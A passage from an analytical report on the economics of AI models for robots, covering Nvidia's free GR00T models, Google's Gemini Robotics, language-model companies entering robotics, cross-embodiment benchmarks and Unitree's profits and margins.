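Google DeepMind sells the planner through the same API as its language models and charges by use, but it chooses which companies get the control models. When it first announced Gemini Robotics in March 2025, it named Apptronik as its partner in building humanoids, and Agile Robots, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Enchanted Tools as early testers. It updated the models in November 2026 and said it had tested them in humanoids on Mercedes production lines, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、Kimi同时出手，国产AI下一个大动作来了*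 (2026).

Working with several hardware companies protects a supplier when one of them fails. Enchanted Tools, a French maker of service robots, went into liquidation at the start of December 2026. Google can also wait for robot makers to become large customers because its advertising business pays for the research, while Physical Intelligence and Skild have to keep persuading investors to fund theirs.

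Nvidia gives away its control models, including GR00T. When it released an earlier version of GR00T, it said that building such models takes "enormous capital and expertise" and that open ones let developers skip the expensive pretraining. By March 2026, Nvidia listed AGIBOT, LG Electronics and NEURA Robotics among the companies adopting GR00T for their humanoids.

Nvidia first presented GR00T 2 on 9 November and included it in a set of open models announced on 1 December. It planned to release the weights and code later that month. GR00T 2 predicts what the camera will see next as well as how the robot should move, so it can learn from videos of people, which contain no motor commands. The robot's maker still has to adapt the model, but this now takes little data and computing. According to *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), Nvidia reports an average success rate of 95% across 50 tasks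 after five demonstrations of each. 易 adds that recording the five demonstrations takes less than three minutes and training takes about half an hour on a single consumer graphics card.

Some of the companies trying GR00T 2 buy robots rather than make them. Foxconn is using it to automate server manufacturing, and Siemens is evaluating it for industrial work. If a factory owner can put Nvidia's model on whichever robot arm it buys, it has less reason to pay extra for an arm that comes with its maker's own model.

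### Why Nvidia can afford to give a model away

Nvidia's strategy is one that the programmer Joel Spolsky described in a 2002 essay on the software business: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." His examples included IBM, which was paying programmers to write free software. IBM had become a consulting business, and its clients needed both software and consultants. If the software was free, they could spend more on IBM's advice.

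The same reasoning applies to a robot, which needs a body, an onboard computer and a model. Suppose the body sells for $25,000, Nvidia's computer for $3,000 and a licence for the model for $12,000, and customers buy 10,000 robots a year at the total price of $40,000. Each computer costs Nvidia $1,000 to make, so Nvidia earns $2,000 a robot, or $20 million a year. The company that owns the model collects $120 million a year in licence fees.

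Nvidia now releases an equally good model for free. The price of a robot drops to $28,000, and customers buy 30,000 a year. Nvidia's earnings on its computers rise by $40 million to $60 million, so the free model pays for itself if it costs less than $40 million a year to develop. The model company loses its $120 million. Nvidia gains only a third of that, and the rest of the benefit goes to the makers of robot bodies, who sell three times as many, and to their customers, who pay $12,000 less per robot.

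The strategy works only if companies that use the free model also buy Nvidia's computers. If a rival's $2,000 computer ran the model equally well, robot makers would take the model from Nvidia and buy the computer from the rival. Nvidia therefore has a reason to make GR00T run best on its own hardware. It has built a smaller version, GR00T 2 Turbo, to run on Jetson Thor, the Nvidia computer inside Unitree's G1 humanoid. Nvidia (2026) has also published a reference design for researchers that combines a Unitree body, Sharpa hands, a Jetson Thor and the GR00T models.

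Nvidia also sells the chips that train robot models, and offering a free model could reduce those sales because a robot maker that skips pretraining does not need to rent thousands of chips for months. But most robot makers could never have paid for that much computing, and those that can afford it are still buying. Figure's deal with Nscale could give it up to 100,000 processors (宋, 2026, *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*). Agility Robotics trains the control model for its Digit humanoid with Nvidia's simulation software and chips (Nvidia, 2026, *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*). Nvidia earns money from companies that build their own models as well as from those that adapt GR00T.

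Robots, cars and drones are still a small business for Nvidia, bringing in about $10 billion of its roughly $303 billion in annual revenue, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Parekh cites. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, expected that business to grow tenfold within a decade. Nvidia can probably fund GR00T for years without any return from humanoids, which a start-up could not do.

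### What is left for companies that sell only models

As with language models, a free robot model limits what anyone else can charge. For example, a packing robot might handle 90,000 items a year, with each failure costing the warehouse $2. If the robot fails on 5% of items with an adapted version of GR00T, which is free, and on 2% with a licensed model, the licensed model prevents 2,700 failures a year and is worth up to $5,400 a year more. If the next GR00T fails on only 3% of items, that difference falls to $1,800 a year, even though the licensed model works as well as before.

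A specialist therefore has to improve at least as fast as Nvidia just to hold its price. It can do better on jobs where failures are expensive, or where a free model does not work at all without months of engineering. 易 thinks precise handling, touch, force control and recovery from errors still need such engineering, and expects start-ups with their own data and real deployment experience to keep an advantage there. Such a company would earn its money by making robots work at a customer's site, which takes far more labour per customer than selling a model.

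Nvidia is also an investor in Skild, even though Nvidia's own GR00T model may hold down Skild's prices. A successful Skild would buy more of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia gains whichever model robot makers choose, as long as the robots and data centres run on its hardware.

### Language-model companies enter robotics

The specialists also face competition from companies that built their models for other purposes. In the first week of December 2026, DeepSeek advertised for researchers who would give its models "eyes and a body", according to InternetUA's *Китайські компанії DeepSeek і Moonshot розробляють фізичний ШІ для роботів* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report. DeepSeek wants candidates who understand both robot control and image data. Global Times reports that MiniMax, a Chinese rival of DeepSeek, is hiring people to develop planning models that break a goal into steps and change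 the plan when something goes wrong.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has a small robotics team that recruits mainly through referrals. Some of the company's researchers have joined the team part-time, and it prefers candidates who have gotten real robots working over language model specialists. Hiring is an early step, and it may be a year or more before any of these companies has a control model that a robot maker can use.

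In August 2026 DeepSeek bought a small stake in the robot maker Unitree, and the two companies agreed to develop models for humanoids together. Baptista reported for Reuters that Unitree will give DeepSeek preference when it buys model training and technical services, and DeepSeek will give Unitree preference when it buys robots. 鞭牛士's *DeepSeek投资宇树科技1.4亿元* (2026) says DeepSeek gets a steady supply of robots and the data they produce, and Unitree gets priority access to DeepSeek's training services.

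Unitree is still building its own models. It planned to spend 2.022 billion yuan (about $300 million) from its share sale on them, nearly half of what it originally meant to raise, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). Its robots also carry Nvidia's models in the reference design, and its agreement with DeepSeek is preferential, not exclusive. Even the largest makers can build, share and adapt models at the same time.

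OpenAI has hired for robotics on a larger scale, but has since reorganised the work. By January 2026 it employed about 100 people, in three shifts, to record robot data at a laboratory in San Francisco. Around the start of June its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced OpenAI Robotics and advertised 19 jobs. In November OpenAI disbanded the separate team (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). The researchers joined its main research group, and the hardware staff joined its product division.

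OpenAI told Shao that at the start of the year it had expected to build robot models on Sora, its video generator, but had since found that general models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly. It described the change as a way to speed up the work. It was also under pressure to cut costs, after an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter. According to *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026), an OpenAI engineer said after the reorganisation that 15 robotics jobs were still open, out of more than 800 across the company. OpenAI still plans to show its own humanoid in 2027.

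Guanya Shi, who teaches robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI seemed to regard robotics as "no longer a special problem". If that is right, companies that build models only for robots will find it hard to compete on price. Programmers and office workers already pay for OpenAI's general model, so OpenAI could sell it to robot makers for little more than the cost of running it, while Physical Intelligence has to recover its training costs from robots alone.

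Language-model companies trained their models on text that they could collect cheaply from the internet. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that they have not yet adapted to gathering data one grasp at a time, which requires paying for machines and staff. This weakness gives robot makers some bargaining power, as Unitree's agreement with DeepSeek suggests.

### Can a robot maker rely on a supplier?

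Other suppliers besides OpenAI may have interests that conflict with their customers'. Google has invested in Apptronik, so other humanoid makers may wonder whether Apptronik will get the best control models before they do. DeepSeek's stake in Unitree could discourage Unitree's Chinese rivals from using DeepSeek's models, although DeepSeek's founder has met the heads of several humanoid companies in recent months.

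Nvidia is a safer supplier in this respect, because it would lose chip sales if it competed with its customers. It has invested in Figure, Skild and NEURA without making any of them its exclusive partner. But it sets the price of the onboard computer, so a maker that has designed a robot around Jetson Thor faces a version of the hold-up problem even though the model was free.

The largest robot makers may refuse to share data because they lose the most by sharing it. In the pool of ten equal makers, each halved its failure rate. If one maker instead contributes half of all the data, joining the pool only doubles the data it can use, and its failure rate falls from 10% to 8%. Its smallest rivals gain far more. The pool may therefore lose the maker whose data is worth most, unless the supplier pays for the recordings or offers that maker a lower price.

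Suppliers depend less on customers' recordings than they used to. Nvidia, for example, trained GR00T 2 largely on video of people. With an open-weight model, a maker doesn't have to send the supplier anything, because it can adapt the model on its own computers. This keeps its data private, but the shared model then learns nothing from robots at work, and makers don't benefit from the mistakes of each other's robots.

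The remaining worry is that a free model may not stay free. Nvidia's terms have changed between versions. *Isaac GR00T N1.7*, a 2026 Nvidia announcement, presented a licence for commercial use as a new feature that would let developers move from research to deployment. A maker that had planned a product around an earlier version would have had to wait or negotiate. Maldonado (2026), in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*, reported that in mid-November Nvidia had not yet published a licence for GR00T 2. Even a model that anyone can download may come with a contract, as Nvidia's *Cosmos-Reason2-2B* does, and a maker's lawyers need to read it before the robots ship.

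A company that has downloaded a model under a suitable licence can usually keep using that copy if the supplier stops releasing new versions. But it would miss later improvements, which matter a great deal while models get much better every year. Suppliers can change their release policies, as Meta did when it switched from open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia as it built up its free robot models, resigned three days after the company presented GR00T 2.

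Nvidia's motive for offering free robot models is more reassuring than its promises. It gains from them as long as they help sell its chips, whoever is chief executive. It might stop offering them for free if other companies' chips ran its GR00T models just as well, or if humanoid sales disappointed and the research no longer seemed worth the cost. Governments could also intervene. Chinese companies ship nearly all the world's humanoids, and many of them rely on Nvidia's robot computers, which the US government still lets Nvidia sell in China although it bars the most powerful AI chips.

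A robot maker can limit the damage by keeping its recordings in a form that it could use to train a different model, and by occasionally testing a second open model, such as π0.5, on its robots. Both precautions cost far less than pretraining a model, but they require the company to have a few engineers of its own who understand robot models, even if it never trains one from scratch.

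## Can one model run many different robots?

A robot maker that adapts a shared model can resist a price rise only if it can switch to another model. In the hold-up example, supplier A could raise its price by almost $3,000 a year per robot because fitting a rival's model to the same fleet would cost $30 million. That cost depends on cross-embodiment, the ability of one model to control robots with different bodies. Several suppliers can compete for every maker's business if a model needs only a few hours of recordings to run an unfamiliar robot, but each maker is stuck with its first model if the switch takes months of work.

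### How robot bodies differ

Every customer of a language model sends and receives text, but robots have no common format for movement. The Franka arm, which many research labs use, has seven joints and usually a two-fingered gripper. The Unitree G1 humanoid that Artificial Analysis simulated has 29 joints and three-fingered hands. On Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid, a single SharpaWave hand can move in 22 separate ways. The seven numbers that control the Franka arm would leave most of a humanoid's joints without a command.

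Cameras differ too. One robot may have a camera on its head while another has one on each wrist, so the same cup appears at a different size and angle. Robots also take commands at different rates. Suppose a model learned on an arm that takes ten commands a second, each moving the gripper up to 2 centimetres, for a top speed of 20 centimetres a second. The same commands sent to an arm that takes 50 a second would move the gripper at up to a metre a second, which could break the cup or hurt somebody.

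### How a model moves from one body to another

The simplest solution is to describe movement in terms that most robot arms share. Six numbers can set how far the gripper moves and turns, and a seventh can set how wide it opens. Each robot's own software then calculates how to move the joints. This works for almost any arm with a gripper, but it doesn't cover the movement of legs or individual fingers.

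Physical Intelligence's π0 uses a list of numbers with room for every joint of the most complicated robot in its training data, and recordings from simpler robots have zeros in the places they don't need. Nvidia's GR00T N1 instead has small input and output layers for each kind of robot. The input layer converts that robot's joint readings into a form that the shared part of the model can use, and the output layer converts the result into commands for that robot's motors. To add a robot, engineers attach new layers and train them on recordings of it.

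Whatever the format, engineers usually have to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on demonstrations recorded on the new robot. A pretrained model can already recognise a cup and has learned how other robots pick one up, so it should need far fewer demonstrations than a model trained from scratch.

### Early evidence from pooled recordings

The first large test was Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 project by Google DeepMind and academic labs. The labs pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, and Google DeepMind trained models on part of the collection using the seven-number format. The researchers did not align the robots' coordinate systems, so the same numbers could send one arm left and another forward. Each model had to infer from the camera image which robot it was controlling.

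The researchers ran about 3,600 trials on six robots. In labs with little data of their own, a small model trained on the pooled recordings succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the method each lab had been using. Where a lab already had a large dataset, the small model was no better than one trained on that lab's data alone, though a much larger model did better with the pooled data. The researchers also tested Google's robot on skills that appeared only in recordings of a different arm. Its success rate rose from 27% to 76% when its model was trained on the pooled data.

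Skills can therefore transfer from one robot body to another. But the robots in these tests were mostly arms with simple grippers, and the training data already included recordings of them. A company building a new humanoid needs to know how well the model works on a body that wasn't in its training data.

In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on wheeled, two-armed robots, which did chores in homes that were not in the training data. Recordings of such robots in homes made up only 2.4% of the training examples. The model did significantly worse when the researchers left out recordings from other kinds of robot, so data from those robots helped it control the wheeled ones.

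### What Google's models can do on different bodies

Google DeepMind has tried one model on a wider range of bodies. Gemini Robotics 1.5 ran on two kinds of two-armed robot and the Apollo humanoid without separate training for each, because Google had trained it on data from all three (Parada, 2025, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*). In July 2026 a single set of weights controlled Apollo with two different kinds of hand, as well as a pair of Franka arms.

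Google's figures for that model, reported in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, show that simple picking carried over better than delicate work. Apollo succeeded in 68% of attempts to pick things up from a table, and the Franka arms in 74% of ordinary pick-and-place attempts. Picking things up from the floor, which requires a humanoid to bend, worked in 46% of attempts. With SharpaWave hands, Apollo unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, but it succeeded in only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 40% of attempts to seal a ziplock bag.

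Parada reported that the version of the model that runs on the robot could adapt to robots it had not been trained on in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google showed it on three two-armed robots with very different shapes and sensors, including the SO101, a cheap hobbyist arm. The announcement gave no success rates for these robots.

Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, claims that the model can control "any type of robot". Google tested it on more than 200 tasks and found relative gains of 30% to 100% in success rates, depending on the type of task. A relative gain of 30% would lift a 50% success rate to 65%. Some tasks improved much more. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, while the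 earlier model failed every time at both.

The best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the production line needed them, and succeeded 96% of the time. Google's planning model tracked the job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), this was a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or how fast the line ran.

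The pilot is good evidence that a shared model can control humanoids doing factory work. But Google has worked with the company that makes these humanoids since 2025, so the pilot doesn't test how quickly Google could do the same for a robot it had never used.

### How much new data a new robot needs

In a more controlled test published in 2025, Nvidia researchers trained GR00T N1 for a set of tasks on a real humanoid, first with all of their demonstrations and then with a tenth of them. Its average success rate was 77% with all the data and 43% with a tenth. An older method without pretraining reached 46% with all the data, so pretraining helped almost as much as having ten times the demonstrations.

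The later systems appear to need even less data, though their makers measured different things:

| Model | New recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 1 to 20 hours | Adapted to a variety of tasks, with a warning that some attempts on other robots would fail |
| GR00T N1 | A tenth of the demonstrations | 43% success, against 77% with all of them |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Usually fewer than 200 examples | Ran on new two-armed robots, with no published success rates |
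| GR00T 2 | Five demonstrations of each task | 95% average success over 50 tasks |

The figure for GR00T 2 counts demonstrations per task, so a robot expected to do 50 jobs would need 250, which is still very few. If two operators earn $50 an hour each, 20 hours of recordings cost $2,000 in wages. Recording demonstrations would therefore be only a small part of a $30 million switching cost. Most of the cost would come from adjusting sensors, testing for safety and improving a robot that succeeds three times in four until it is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

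### Do independent tests agree?

Most of these results come from the companies that make the models, and each company chose its own tasks. For a fairer test, *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) compared rival models on the same type of robot at seven academic institutions. An evaluator sets up a scene, types an instruction and watches two models attempt it without knowing which is which. The researchers collected more than 600 of these comparisons across seven models, or about 30 per pair. They found that this method ranked the models more accurately than conventional tests with fixed tasks at one site.

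Researchers can also compare models in simulation, which is much cheaper. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, introduces simulated homes with a set of standard tasks and reports a strong correlation between results there and on real robots. AIAIAI.FYI lists a score of 20.5% on these tasks for π0.5 and 30.8% for Ash-Droid, Multiverse Computing's compressed version of it. Both figures come from Multiverse. If they hold up, a smaller company improved a free model's score by half while shrinking it, which would be a bad sign for anyone hoping to charge for a model of that quality.

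But scores for the same model vary widely from one test to another. *Atomic Policy* (2026) used one of the harder MolmoSpaces tasks, in which a Franka arm has 40 seconds to pick up a named object and put it within 5 centimetres of another. Without fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in 3% of 200 attempts, and fine-tuning raised this only to 7.5%. MolmoBot, a robot model from the institute that made the benchmark, succeeded in 37% without fine-tuning. The study's method, which splits the job into phases and uses a language model to plan and check them, reached 48.5%.

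MolmoBot had an advantage because it trained on simulated data made in the MolmoSpaces environments, but it also did well on a real arm. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), researchers gave each model three attempts at each of ten tasks in a workroom, such as putting a mug in a box. MolmoBot succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts, π0.5 in eight and π0 in one. A version of MolmoBot that copied π0's design succeeded in 18, so most of the difference between that version and π0 probably came from the training data.

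The models' rankings are more consistent across tests than their scores. MolmoBot beat π0.5 both in simulation and on the real arm, and π0.5 beat the older π0. But π0.5's success rate ranged from 3% to 27%, so a robot maker can't use a published success rate to predict how a model will do in its own factory. Small gaps between models also mean little. *Atomic Policy* tested its fine-tuned models on only 20 scenes, so its five-point lead over a fine-tuned MolmoBot is a difference of one scene.

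All of these comparisons rank models on a familiar robot, which is a more serious limitation for a company that designs its own. RoboArena and the MolmoBot tests used Franka arms, which appear in a great deal of public training data. The model that ranks first on a Franka arm could still be the hardest to adapt to a new humanoid.

### How far ahead are the closed models?

Closed models' lead over open ones is harder to measure in robotics than in language modeling, because only Google's partners can use its control models. Google's 96% in a car factory and MolmoBot's 90% in a workroom come from tests too different to show which model is better.

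Playground, which sells evaluations, combines results from many benchmarks into one rating, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. Against π0, the best model of October 2024, GPT-6.2 Astra has odds of about 100 to 1, and the models that led between August and October had odds of about 20 to 1. Claude Fable 5.2, Astra's nearest rival, has odds of about 50 to 1 against π0, so Astra's odds against it are only about 2 to 1.

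Nine of the ten highest-rated systems on 23 November had come out in the previous three months. Such rapid turnover is one sign of a commodity, but the newest system is also much better than last summer's best model, so customers might pay extra for it even if its lead lasts only a few weeks.

Astra and Fable are both closed. The dedicated robot models, several of which are open, are improving more slowly, so the main gap is now between two companies' general models and everyone else's robot models.

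### General language models as robot controllers

Differences between robot bodies could matter much less with a general model, because engineers can describe a new robot to it in words. Artificial Analysis tried something like this with a simulated Unitree G1. Each language model had five practice episodes for each of ten tasks. It could write notes and code during practice, and only those files carried over to ten scored episodes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

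GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra was perfect at the toy piano, at adding on an abacus and at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. The models handled awkward objects poorly, getting only five dishes into the rack across 90 episodes of the dishwasher task.

The language models interpreted the scene, planned the task and wrote programs to carry it out. A trained control model was probably keeping the robot upright while the language model chose its path. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. Before Astra's release, Anthropic had found that frontier models could not control a humanoid unaided.

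A model learned what it needed in five attempts, without anyone collecting demonstrations for each task. This matters for competition because a rival's model could do the same just as quickly. If the approach works well enough on real robots, a robot maker could change model suppliers almost as easily as a software company does.

Nvidia has already done something similar in its own research. According to 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), Nvidia's robotics director, Jim Fan, said his team put GPT-6 Astra into its existing framework the day the model came out, and scores on all its benchmarks rose to about 99% overnight. By October, the article says, Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly better than Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was better value. The framework stayed in place while the models inside it changed, as in a market for interchangeable parts.

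Results on real robots are more modest but improving quickly. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tests models on a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% two months later. The newer model tied a knot. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in 143 valid attempts.

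How a model connects to the robot also affects its performance. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared several methods on a two-armed robot for Toloka, which sells training data. When GPT-6 Astra used camera images to guide the movements itself, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a test that required choosing the right object, while a conventional control system succeeded in 30%. When Astra could only choose from ready-made movements with text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test.

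General models also depend on a description of the robot's body. In the RoboColiseum tests that 华尔街见闻 describes, a model that wasn't given the gripper's shape had trouble positioning it. Another recognised a cooking pot but picked it up awkwardly until the researchers told it to hold the handles. Writing such instructions takes far less work than recording demonstrations, so this weakness doesn't tie a robot maker to one supplier.

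But general models are not equally good at this work. Playground found that language models with higher coding scores usually control robots better. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 rate well above what their coding scores predict, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro are close to the trend. Playground thinks the leading labs have started to train their models specifically for robots, though its public results can't confirm that. If Playground is right, some labs may lead in robot control for a while, as Anthropic did in coding.

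Robot companies have so far found general models most useful for planning. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, said in October that GPT-6 had helped robots make breakthroughs in task planning and navigation, according to 凤凰网. Most people at IROS 2026, a robotics conference, expected both general models and dedicated robot models to keep a role, 未尽研究 reports. Unitree can therefore rent its planning model from whichever lab is best or cheapest and still spend its own money on control.

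### Speed, long shifts and touch

General models are still far too slow for most paid work. In the RoboColiseum experiments, the system averaged 32.5 minutes on an instruction-following task with its full set of aids. When the researchers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target, the average rose to more than 58 minutes.

Toropov's tests were also expensive, at about $5 an episode. At that price, a packing robot that handled 90,000 items a year would cost $450,000 to run, many times the wages it saved. Dedicated models are much faster, but speed is a weakness for them too. Parada wrote in July that Google's robots still had to improve their movement speed, though Gemini Robotics 2.5 was 20% to 30% faster than its predecessor.

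The tests are also weak evidence of how robots would perform over long shifts. If the 96% at Mercedes refers to single brackets, a robot that picks one every 30 seconds would fail about five times an hour. To fail only once in an eight-hour shift, or 960 picks, it would need a success rate of about 99.9%. Spirit AI, a Chinese company that builds robot models, reports 90% on simple tasks in structured living rooms, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026). Its robots already work on production lines at the battery maker CATL, but there are only tens of them.

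The difference between 96% and 99.9% success affects whether models are interchangeable. Two models that both succeed 75% of the time in a laboratory may need very different amounts of engineering to reach 99.9% on a particular robot, and a robot maker that changed models would have to repeat much of that engineering. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on controlling robots with language models, warns that such control may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where a mistake could injure somebody.

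Touch may be the hardest thing to share between different robots. Video of people, which now supplies much of the training data for robot models, doesn't record how hard a hand is pressing. Robots with touch sensors have different kinds in different places, so one company's readings are of limited use to another. Gao Yang, Spirit AI's chief scientist, told Reuters that fine movements such as unscrewing a bottle cap were still difficult, and that simulators handled flexible objects such as cables poorly.

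Robots can do some delicate work without touch sensors. The designer of a set of humanoid tests told Scientific American that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter had seemed to require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone after enough demonstrations. If cameras are enough for most jobs, it will be fairly easy to move a model from one robot to another. But if the valuable jobs need touch, a company such as Figure, which designs its own fingertip sensors and records their measurements, will have data that no shared model was trained on.

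## How profit divides between the robot's body and its model

A robot needs both a body and a model to work, so what a customer pays has to cover both. The profit tends to go to the seller who is harder to replace. If one model can run on many bodies, a robot maker can switch model suppliers, but a model supplier can also sell to other robot makers. Which of them gains depends on whether good bodies or good models are scarcer.

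### Two theories of where profit goes

In 1986 the economist David Teece asked why inventors often earn less from their inventions than the companies that copy them. An invention rarely makes money without things like factories, sales staff and repair services, which Teece called complementary assets. If patents or secrecy protect the invention, the inventor can hire these and keep the profit. If rivals can copy it, the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets that are hard to get.

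One of Teece's examples was EMI, a British music and electronics company that brought the medical CT scanner to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and quick repairs. General Electric had an American network to provide them, but EMI did not. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the business within eight. A complementary asset earns this kind of profit only if it is scarce. Anyone can rent an ordinary warehouse, so its landlord gets only the usual rent. A network of technicians who can repair one kind of robot is scarcer because it takes years to build.

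In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School and Michael Raynor argued that customers pay extra for improvements while a product is not good enough for them. Once one layer of the product is more than good enough, customers stop paying for improvements to that layer, standard connections let them mix suppliers, and the layer commoditises. Profit then moves to the neighbouring layer that still limits the product's performance.

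The two theories can lead to different predictions about robot models. These models still fail too often for most paid work, so Christensen's theory implies that the companies making them will earn the profit. Teece's theory adds the condition that competitors can't easily match a company's model. If ten companies sell models that all fail 4% of the time, customers may badly want a better one, but they have no reason to pay one of the ten more than the others.

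Bodies aren't good enough yet either. Unitree's G1 humanoid runs for about two hours on a battery (chinatechbite, 2026, *Unitree Going Public*). The obstacles Unitree describes to investors include motion stability, the integration of hardware with software, perception, and a shortage of data (Yicai Global, 2026, *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%*). Christensen expected companies that design all the parts together to do best at this stage, because they can tune each part to the others. That supports Figure's decision to make both the body and the model.

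### When both halves are scarce

In the earlier packing example, $32,000 a year was left after paying for the robot's body and computing. If rivals can easily copy either the body or the model, but not both, the company that owns the other can keep nearly all of that money. If they can easily copy both, the money goes to the warehouse. A robot maker whose body is becoming a commodity therefore can't assume that the profit will move to the model.

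If only one company sells the robot's body and only one other sells its model, the two have to share the profit, and together they may earn less than a single company selling both would. Suppose 12,000 customers would buy a robot at cost, and one fewer would buy for each dollar a year added to the price. A company that sold both the body and the model would charge $6,000 a year above cost, keep 6,000 customers and earn $36 million a year.

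Two separate sellers would each charge $4,000 above cost, because each ignores how its own price increase reduces the other's sales. The total price would then be $8,000 above cost, and only 4,000 customers would buy. Each seller would earn $16 million, for a total of $32 million. Customers would pay more than if one company sold both parts, and the sellers would earn less in total. The two could avoid this by agreeing on a price. A company like Figure doesn't need an agreement because it makes both the body and the model.

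### What Unitree earns from bodies

Unitree's accounts are the best public evidence of what robot bodies earn. In 2025 the company had revenue of 1.699 billion yuan (about $250 million) and a gross margin of 60.13% on its core business, according to Global Times. Its humanoids brought in 868 million yuan, just over half the total. It shipped more than 5,500 of them, so the average price was about 158,000 yuan ($23,000).

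Most buyers used the robots for research and education, which accounted for 73.6% of humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026). Commercial uses such as shopping malls and exhibitions made up 17.39%, and industry only 9.01%.

University laboratories often buy humanoids to test their own software, so they may be willing to pay for a body without a general robot model. Unitree was selling mostly such bodies when it filed for its share sale in March 2026. Its robots ran its own software for walking and balance, and the G1 came with a language model, but Unitree had not yet put its own general robot model into its products at scale.

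The 60% margin therefore shows that a body can be very profitable when customers supply the rest. It is much weaker evidence of what a factory would pay for the same body if it also had to buy a model that could do the job.

### Falling prices for humanoids

Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 593,400 yuan in 2023, when the company shipped five, and 260,400 yuan in 2024, when it shipped 412, according to chinatechbite. The average fell by about another 40% in 2025.

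The gross margin on humanoids fell more slowly, from 69.26% in 2024 to 62.9% in the first nine months of 2025, according to Caixin's *Unitree Robotics Files for $608 Million STAR Market IPO* (2026). If the margin stayed at 62.9% for all of 2025, the average cost of making a humanoid fell from about 80,000 yuan to 58,000, and the gross profit on each fell from about 180,000 yuan to 99,000. But Unitree sold 13 times as many, so its total gross profit on humanoids rose about sevenfold.

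Some of the price drop came from selling smaller robots. The G1, which is about 1.3 metres tall, started at 99,000 yuan. But Unitree has also cut the prices of existing robots, lowering its entry-level R1 from 39,900 yuan to 29,900 in June 2026.

Humanoid prices kept falling in 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers' Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* (2026) reports that Unitree delivered 18,000 humanoids in the first seven months. Its revenue from all products over nine months was 1.817 billion yuan, so even if all of it came from those humanoids, they would have averaged 101,000 yuan each. If the delivery figure is right, the average price fell by more than a third in a year.

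### Did Unitree's profit rise or fall?

Unitree's profit for the first nine months of 2026 either rose by 271% or fell by 19%, depending on whether one-off items count.

| First nine months | Net profit | Net profit without one-off items |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 105 million yuan | About 430 million yuan |
| 2026 | 387 million yuan | 349 million yuan |
| Change | Up 271% | Down 19% |

The main one-off item was an expense of about 349 million yuan in 2025 for shares granted under incentive plans. By coincidence, the 2026 profit without one-off items was the same amount. The expense made 2025 profit unusually low, and its absence in 2026 explains most of the 271% rise.

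The same expense explains why sources disagree about Unitree's profit for the whole of 2025. Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026) gives a net profit of 590 million yuan, which excludes the expense. 鞭牛士 reports that the share sale valued Unitree at nearly 61 billion yuan, or 219 times its earnings, which implies a profit of about 278 million yuan with the expense included.

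Profit excluding one-off items is a better guide to how the business is doing, and it fell throughout 2026. Yicai reports a 53% drop in the first quarter, to 40.2 million yuan, probably on this measure. The first-half decline was 19%, according to 虎嗅网's *同样卖超10亿元，优必选和宇树的财务曲线为何反着来？* (2026). In the third quarter, profit fell by 17% with or without one-off items, even though revenue rose by 70%.

Higher sales added about 280 million yuan to gross profit over the nine months, but Unitree spent about 170 million more on research and 150 million more on selling. Some of the extra selling expense paid for promotion around China's televised Spring Festival Gala. Unitree could cut much of this added spending.

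Unitree's gross margin fell by about 5.7 percentage points, which is more worrying for anyone who expects robot bodies to stay profitable. Gasgoo estimates that the drop cost the company roughly 100 million yuan. 虎嗅网 puts the first-half margin at 56%, so the third-quarter margin must have been close to 50%.

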